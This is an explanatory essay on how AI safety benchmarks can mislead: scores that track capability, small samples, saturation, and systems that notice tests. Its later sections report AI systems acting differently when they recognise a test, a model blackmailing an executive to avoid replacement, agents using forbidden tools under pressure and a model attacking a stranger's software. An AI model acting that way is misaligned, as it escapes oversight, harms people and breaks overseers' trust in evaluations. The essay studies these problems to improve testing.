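1. They choose many models from many developers and score each one on several capability tests.
2. They rescale the tests to have the same average and spread, so that no test counts for more because of its units.
3. They combine the tests into one capability score for each model.
4. They rank the models by capability and by safety, and measure how well the rankings agree.
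5. They choose an outcome that neither score includes, such as the number of tables each agent deletes in a trial, and work out whether the safety score predicts it among equally capable models.

Statisticians usually combine the tests by calculating the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. It represents what the tests have in common. If 12 tests all had a correlation of 0.675 with one another, this component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12, or about 70%, of their total variation.

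To compare the rankings, they use Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety rank | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Four of these models differ by one place and the fifth doesn't differ, so the sum of the squared differences is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Using ranks keeps one extreme score from dominating the result.

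### Hold capability constant

Suppose that the safety score has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, which here is how few tables the agents delete. That looks useful. But the safety score also has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has one of 0.7 with the outcome. Capability alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, between the safety score and the outcome. The *partial correlation* is what remains, rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

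(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.04 ÷ 0.43 = 0.09

Among equally capable agents, the safety score would barely help predict which one deletes fewer tables. If the score's correlation with capability had been 0.3 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would have been 0.57.

Wang and colleagues use an equivalent method that is easier to picture. They fit one line that predicts each model's safety rank from its capability rank, and another that predicts its outcome rank from the same capability rank. They then correlate the two lines' errors. If the safety score adds information about outcomes beyond capability, a model that is safer than its capability predicts should also have a better outcome than its capability predicts.

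If the correlation between the safety score and the outcome were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would fall from 0.09 to −0.14. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.38 to 0.53, so the score could still be fairly useful or somewhat misleading. The method also removes only the capability that the testers measured. If their tests cover general knowledge but not skill with tools, that skill can raise both the safety score and the outcome, and it will be mistaken for safety.

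### Half of the benchmarks tracked capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues started the current debate with *Safetywashing* (2024), named for the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They carried out the first four steps on 26 chat models and 27 base models (models that can continue a text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions). Their 12 capability tests covered subjects from school mathematics to medicine, and one component captured 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then correlated that component with scores on safety benchmarks, counting higher scores as safer.

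As a yardstick, they cited the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, which is 0.815. Their own capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and they treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
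|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Accurate reading of long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Resisting sentences written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests worded to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
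| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Benchmarks on similar topics often differed in this, as ETHICS and Sycophancy did. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge and Sycophancy tests conduct, though they warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, had a correlation of −0.37 on questions that give too little information to answer and 0.77 on questions that give enough. Its designers included the answerable questions for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure.

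Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because a developer can't use it to pass off a more capable model as a safer one. But a correlation of −0.88 with capability is as bad as 0.88 for separating safety from capability, since the WMDP score is very nearly a capability score with its sign reversed.

Sometimes testers can remove capability from the score itself. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of it, the Brier score, is lower for better models. For a model that always states the same confidence, it equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Compare two models:

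- right 60% of the time, always 60% confident: 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- right 90% of the time, always 80% confident: 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

The second model gets the better score, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy. Dropping the second term, which leaves only the gap, reduced the correlation to 0.20.

### Slope, history and cause

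*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post summarising the paper, drew some good objections from readers. A commenter called nostalgebraist argued that a benchmark is open to safetywashing if its score rises a lot when capability rises, and that the slope measures this better than the correlation does. The two are related:

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores ÷ spread of capability scores)

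Suppose one benchmark has a 0.9 correlation with capability, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point. A model one standard deviation more capable would gain 0.9 points, too few for a company to advertise. Another benchmark has a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 20 points, so the same model would gain 10 points. The second benchmark is more useful for safetywashing, but ranking the two by correlation would put the first on top. In reply to this argument, adamk largely agreed and added that a real safety improvement would stand out on the first kind of benchmark.

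Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that the correlations partly reflect changes over time. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have usually put more safety work into them, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. In the paper, for example, the correlation on the human jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Because of this, adamk recommended comparing models built with the same mix of training methods.

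Greater capability may also make systems safer. For example, the agent deleted the billing table because it understood the software poorly, so scores on a benchmark that tests for such accidents should rise with capability. The partial correlation can't show whether capability has this effect, because if understanding software prevents deletions, holding capability constant removes the part of the safety score that predicts them. A partial correlation of 0.09 would then mean that the benchmark added little to the capability tests, though it could still correctly identify which agent deletes fewer tables.

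An experiment on a single model is better evidence. The developer can give the agent some safety training, confirm that its capability scores haven't changed, and check whether the benchmark score and the number of deletions in a trial change together. Ren and colleagues accept that comparisons within one model can work, since even the Brier score can fairly rank calibration methods on the same model. But they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easy way to raise the score.

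They also conclude from high correlations that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability doesn't solve. More capable models aren't necessarily safer overall, because they also have more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests.

### A trade-off that vanished with more models

Wang and colleagues' audit, published in July 2026, covers four benchmarks and up to 22 models from nine developers. R-Judge is the record-sorting test from the first section. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

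The first seven models seemed to show a trade-off, with those best at recognising harmless records on R-Judge doing worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The correlation between recognising harmless records and general knowledge also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. The link between general knowledge and blackmail in staged scenarios, mentioned in the first section, weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40.

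Even if two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation varies by chance from one set of models to the next, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The number of models also overstates the evidence, because models from one developer tend to share training data, methods and rules about what to refuse. Suppose that six developers supply three models each, and that 70% of the variation in both scores is between developers. The 18 models then give about as much information about the correlation as this many unrelated ones:

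18 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 9

In the audit, leaving out one developer at a time moved the +0.02 correlation to values between −0.22 and +0.39. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, shows how differences between developers can produce a correlation between safety and capability. Across nine models, safety had a −0.35 correlation with general capability, so the more capable models seemed less safe. But general models from Chinese developers ranked highest on safety, and all three American models were in the bottom four. The correlation may reflect a difference between the two countries' developers, or between their rules and the benchmark's, more than any effect of capability on safety. With only nine models, its confidence interval is also wide, from about −0.82 to 0.41.

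Testing the same models many times doesn't solve the problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, which gave 100 pairs of scores. A model's general knowledge in a language correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks in that language, so knowledge seemed to protect models. The paper then subtracted each model's average and each language's average, to test whether a model that is unusually good at a language, compared with its own average and with other models, is also harder to attack in it. The correlation fell to −0.03.

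Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on human-rights scenarios, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on average for avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. On this benchmark, at least, the more capable model was little or no safer.

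### A model that always answers "unsafe"

A score can also fail for a simpler reason than capability. R-Judge's main measure is the F1 score, the combined measure from the section on drug trials. The benchmark has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe. A program that read nothing and answered "unsafe" every time would catch all 301 and raise 270 false alarms:

2 × 301 ÷ (2 × 301 + 270) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored below this, although all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared the most harmless records (97%), but its F1 score was only 0.702. If testers instead average the shares of unsafe records caught and harmless records cleared, the constant answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

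AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B got the highest safety score of the 18 models, but it was one of the weakest on hard science questions, and on R-Judge it called 96% of the harmless records unsafe. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't complete the tasks.

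### A correlation of zero is not enough

Random scores would also have a correlation of about zero with capability, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety. Testers also need convergent evidence, meaning that the benchmark agrees with other tests of the same property. In one good example from the audit by Wang and colleagues, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, with general knowledge held constant. When they resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that and not of safety in general. None of the three benchmarks with enough models had a clear link to success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

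*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compared 56 benchmarks, cautions that safety benchmarks may disagree because safety has several dimensions, not because the benchmarks are badly designed. That is a reason not to average them, but HELM Safety averages five into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether even one of those five, HarmBench, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

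A more direct way to keep capability out of a safety score is to make the harmful action easy, as the section on drivers noted. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave each model a task with a safe tool and a forbidden tool, and told it that either would work. The safe tool always returned an error. The model then received messages from increasingly senior people, who pressed it to finish because of, for example, a deadline or a loss of money. The score is the share of the 5,874 scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool. It ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although nearly every model said the tool was off limits when asked.

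Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and conclude that capability and this tendency are largely separate. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only 12 models from five developers and the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.50 to 0.64. Even the direction is unclear, since the caption of their chart relates capability to the harmful tendency and the text relates it to safety. The benchmark's design is better evidence than the correlation that it measures something other than capability. But surface details still affect the scores, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings in place.

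### Weigh failures by how often people ask

Even a valid score may be a poor guide to harm if it only counts passes and failures, as most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed do. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only known dangers with triggers chosen in advance, and that 68% test a single exchange instead of a conversation. Their formula for weighting failures, which the first section applied to two types of request, is:

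weighted rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They give results for four types of request to Claude 3 Haiku, but two of the four don't follow from the formula. The table gives bad answers per million queries:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Printed result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
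| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,010 |

Swapping the shares of real queries for violence and sexual content reproduces their printed results exactly. A developer who trusted the printed results would work on violence first, while one who recomputed them from the printed shares would start with sexual content. If the swap is in the column of shares rather than in the calculation, the printed order is right. Only the underlying chat data can show where the swap happened.

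The method also assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's requests. In another example, Yu and colleagues include severity by estimating the harm from poor replies to American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave an inadequate reply 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did about 14 times as much potential harm, mainly because they put its share of teenage users at 59% and Claude Sonnet 5's at 3%. That estimate is useful to a health official deciding which company to call, but it would be an unfair grade for the model because a company would look worse each time it won customers. It would also partly reflect capability, since people prefer more capable models. Developers should publish the failure rate and the weighted harm estimate together.

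### What to report beside a safety score

Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to come with its capability correlation. Wang and colleagues would add the models tested, the method of scoring and the counts behind any combined score. Together with the problems above, this suggests a short list:

- the score of a program that always gives the same answer, such as refusing everything
- both error rates, so that a reader can see over-refusal as well as harmful help
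- the correlation with capability and its slope, with the numbers of models and developers
- how far the correlation moves when the testers leave out one developer at a time
- what the score predicts once capability is held constant, and which capability tests they used
- how common and how serious the tested failures are in real use

A buyer could use these figures to judge the agent whose score rose from 70 to 90. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the benchmark's designers tested 30 models and found a correlation of 0.7 with capability, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.85, and that a model one standard deviation more capable typically scores 9 points higher. If the new agent is two standard deviations more capable than the old one, capability alone would be expected to add 18 points. The remaining 2 points are no evidence that the developer's safety work had any effect, because the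 scores of equally capable models have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

A buyer that doesn't want its tables deleted has no reason to care whether the agent leaves them alone out of caution or because it understands the billing system better. If the benchmark counts deletions on a realistic copy of the database, a score that tracks capability is still a good reason to choose one agent over another. But such a score doesn't justify believing a developer's claim of progress in safety research, or giving that research more money.

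A safety benchmark whose scores correlate with capability is also worth keeping because it can reveal exceptions. Claude Mythos 5 was among the most capable models available when it attacked a stranger's software project in UK AISI's test. A developer who had stopped running such a benchmark because capability predicted its results would miss the first model whose safety score didn't fit its capability.

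## Guard the measure against gaming and saturation

A safety score can pass every check in the last section and still lose its value within a few years, because makers respond to it. Every product may come to pass the test, so that the score no longer helps anyone choose between them. Makers may improve only the part that testers examine. Or the product may detect the test and behave differently during it.

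### When every car passes

From 2009, IIHS measured roof strength by slowly pressing an angled metal plate onto one side of a car's roof until it had crushed the roof by 5 inches. Engineers divided the peak force by the car's weight, and a ratio of 4 or more earned a good rating. To earn that rating, a 1,500 kg car needed a roof that could bear 6 tonnes. According to IIHS's *Roof strength*, the test ended in 2022 because virtually all vehicles were earning good ratings and an updated federal standard was similar to the requirement for a good rating.

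The second reason is weaker than the first. The federal standard requires a ratio of 3 for most cars, which IIHS would have rated marginal, and Schumacher and colleagues also place it in the marginal range. A carmaker could now save weight by letting the ratio fall from 4 to 3, and no rating would show the loss. There is no evidence that any carmaker has done so, but retesting a few roofs every few years would be a cheap way to find out.

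The first test of automatic braking ended in the same year. It ran at 12 and 25 mph, and by the end of 2022 every car tested was earning the top rating. IIHS (2024) replaced it with the faster test described earlier, which adds a motorcycle and a truck trailer. A marginal rating on the new test requires better braking than the top rating on the old one did. Among the first ten small SUVs tested, the Subaru Forester avoided the car target at every speed, while the Chevrolet Equinox barely slowed for the motorcycle.

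The warning sign of saturation appears well before every car passes. One way to see it is to take every possible pair of cars and count the pairs that the test rates differently:

| Test | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Pairs with different ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test, April 2024 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| New test, February 2025 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 288 of 435 (66%) |

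In the old test's last months, the figure was zero. *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2025) gives the February ratings. The two batches aren't strictly comparable, because the first contained only small SUVs, but the trend has continued. In April 2024, 30% of the cars rated good or acceptable. IIHS (2026) reported that by March 2026 more than 77% of that year's models did. Much of this is good news, since the cars brake better, but the test is already becoming less useful to buyers.

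IIHS responds by finding out which accidents still happen and building the next test from them, as it did with the small overlap test. It chose the new braking targets because rear-end crashes with semitrailers kill more than 400 people a year in the United States and rear impacts kill more than 200 motorcyclists. It likewise revised the 40% overlap test in 2022 to emphasise the back seat, after most models had earned good ratings for over a decade. Minivans still do poorly on the revised test, and none had won a 2026 award by March.

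The company with the maintenance agent could do the same. If the agent passes every staged deletion, the company should sort the remaining losses and near misses by cause and base the next test on the most common or most damaging causes. The new test will look hard because it consists of things the current agent gets wrong, so a fall from 99% on the old test to 40% on the new one would not mean that the agent had become more dangerous. To keep a continuous record, the company would have to run both tests on the same agents at least once.

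### The untested side of the car

IIHS ran its small overlap test only on the driver's side at first, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. In 2016 its engineers ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all rated good on the driver's side. One would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. Mueller and Nolan (2016) attribute the difference mainly to the cabin collapsing more on the passenger's side, in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*.

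IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that, at the worst point, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's side of the Toyota RAV4 than into the driver's side, and 10 inches further in the Nissan Rogue. The RAV4's door opened, and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off completely. Engineers could see the uneven design of both cars after removing the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides but rated marginal on the passenger's side, perhaps because Subaru had used thicker or stronger metal on the driver's side.

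The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of a car, so the two sides are never quite the same. But when the engineers ran the 40% overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car, so carmakers had a reason to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. This suggests that the small overlap test, rather than the basic layout of a car, caused the RAV4's weak side.

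IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant more cars improved sooner, so they had not cheated by doing so. It began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first official batch had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), and by 2023 virtually every vehicle tested was rated good on both sides. The gap between the two sides had probably caused few deaths, since Schumacher and colleagues credit the passenger-side test with saving about 185 people by 2024, compared with about 3,600 for the driver-side test.

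A tester can discourage this kind of tuning without doubling the number of tests. Under IIHS's *Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022), engineers chose which side of the roof to test at random, unless the roof looked asymmetrical, in which case they tested the side they judged weaker. With random selection alone, a carmaker that strengthened only one side on ten models would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping notice on all ten.

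For an AI model, the counterpart of the passenger's side is a set of new test cases as hard as the published ones. Suppose the maintenance agent handles 95% of 200 published scenarios safely but only 70% of 200 new ones. The gap is 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 32, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has probably trained the agent on cases like the published ones. That training may have made the agent somewhat safer, just as the RAV4's driver was better off, but the 95% no longer measures how safely it handles cases it wasn't trained on.

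### The Volkswagen diesels

Regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University instead measured exhaust on the road and published their results in 2014. They tested three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, funded the work with an award of $69,387, according to the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019).

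*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) measured nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and aggravate asthma. The American limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre. California's regulators also tested the study's two Volkswagens in their own laboratory.

| Car | Laboratory | Highway | Los Angeles streets | Mountain road |
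|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| BMW X5 | – | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

Both Volkswagens were well under the limit in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The researchers had ruled out the obvious explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and each drive started with a warm engine, which should have made the exhaust cleaner. In a check using the Passat, the portable instruments read 5% to 19% lower than the laboratory's.

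Some gap between laboratory and road emissions is normal. Carder told West Virginia University (2017) that a three- to fourfold gap in trip averages would not have surprised the team. The Jetta's emissions on the mountain road were nearly 70 times its laboratory result. The BMW stayed close to the limit on the same roads, except in the mountains. Thompson and colleagues suggested several reasons why the Passat did much worse than the BMW, including an undersized catalyst and a different strategy for controlling the exhaust treatment. They also warned against generalising from three cars.

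The real explanation was cheating software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers had realised that they couldn't build a diesel that both met the American limit and attracted enough buyers, so they wrote a program that recognised the published speed schedule. The car ran its emission controls in full during a test and cut them back at other times, when it emitted up to 40 times the limit. For more than 18 months after the study came out, Volkswagen gave regulators data meant to suggest innocent mechanical problems. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university and the ICCT with raising the questions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. By then it had been selling such cars for about seven model years, and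 the total reached about 590,000.

A fixed speed schedule lets testers compare cars fairly, as a fixed crash does, but it also lets software recognise the test and change the car's behaviour. Crash testers don't face this problem because a car body can't change its structure before it hits a barrier. The problem arises for any system that can sense its surroundings and act on them.

The remedy was to have someone other than the maker measure cars in ordinary use. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), records that the agency added screening for such software that month. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment. Other makers may have used such software too. ICCT reviewed tests of European diesels built before on-road testing began there in 2017, and found emissions it considered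 suspicious in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. ICCT set those thresholds itself, and a high reading does not prove that a car has cheating software.

### Models that notice the test

An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. If you picked one of each at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

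Models have become much stronger since, and results from 2026 suggest that they also recognize tests more often. The newer Anthropic models that did better in UK AISI's scenarios, and the one that scored best on Anthropic's own audit, were also more likely to notice the test. They may behave better in general, or only when they think they are being tested.

Recognizing a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that it can. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a staged office where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the whole difference. For example, a model already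 inclined to blackmail may be less likely to remark that the scene looks staged.

The pattern isn't universal either. In UK AISI's replays, Mythos 5 attacked even when it had ample evidence that the target was real. The belief can also have the opposite effect, since an agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation may be more reckless with it.

A more capable model should be better at spotting a test, because the knowledge that makes it better at its job also helps it recognize a staged setting. The maintenance agent has to know what a working company's database looks like, so it will find it odd if the customer table has 12 rows, nobody has logged in for a year, and a bug report gives it an unusually convenient chance to do harm. Developers can't simply train this ability away, because agents also need it to catch forged invoices and attackers' fake instructions.

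A score can therefore improve while conduct stays the same. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agent does something harmful in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests:

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Harm measured in tests | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

Three successive versions with these figures would appear steadily safer. A tester could count only the runs in which the agent didn't mention a test, but this helps only to the extent that the agent writes down what it notices. If the last version mentions the test in only half of the runs where it recognises one, the rate in the runs counted is 2.6%, still far below the true 10%.

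### Hidden tests, live records and outside testers

Keeping tests hidden from developers works well against tuning, but each test can be used only a limited number of times. When an outside tester sends questions to a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them afterwards, so testers need a steady supply of new ones. Hidden tests do much less to stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, because a new question can still look like a test.

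Measuring agents in ordinary use is the closest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. A diesel pollutes on every drive, so a few hours of testing were enough to expose it. An agent's deletions are much rarer, so the company would do better to compare the staged and live rates of a more frequent event, such as commands that the database refuses. Suppose the agent triggers 10 refusals in 5,000 staged tasks and 15 in 1,500 live ones. The live rate is then five times the staged rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 for the ratio.

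That gap alone wouldn't show that the agent behaves better in tests, since live tasks may be messier. The company needs to run a second model on the same staged and live tasks for comparison, as the road tests did with the BMW. If the second model's refusals rise only by half, the first agent deserves a closer look. Live measurement also raises two problems that the road tests didn't: some customers will object to anyone reading their records, and the agent can do real damage while the company watches.

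Independent testing is harder to arrange for AI models than it was for cars. Anyone can buy a car and attach instruments to it. Outsiders can rent most AI models, but only the developer and its customers see what the models do in live use. Even honest outside testers can end up measuring the model's best behaviour if they work only with staged scenarios, as UK AISI's doubts about Opus 5.5 illustrate. To avoid this, they would need to choose their own sample of live records, with names and other personal details removed.

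Without that access, independent testing could become symbolic compliance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards among the organisational hazards behind past disasters, and warns that people can come to carry out risk management for its own sake.

Customers may be better placed than professional testers to check a developer's published test results. The company that runs the maintenance agent owns its logs and gains nothing from a flattering score. If 50 such companies each reported how many live tasks their agents had done and how many commands their databases had refused, they could compare the pooled rate of refused commands per task with the developer's results without sharing their own customers' records.
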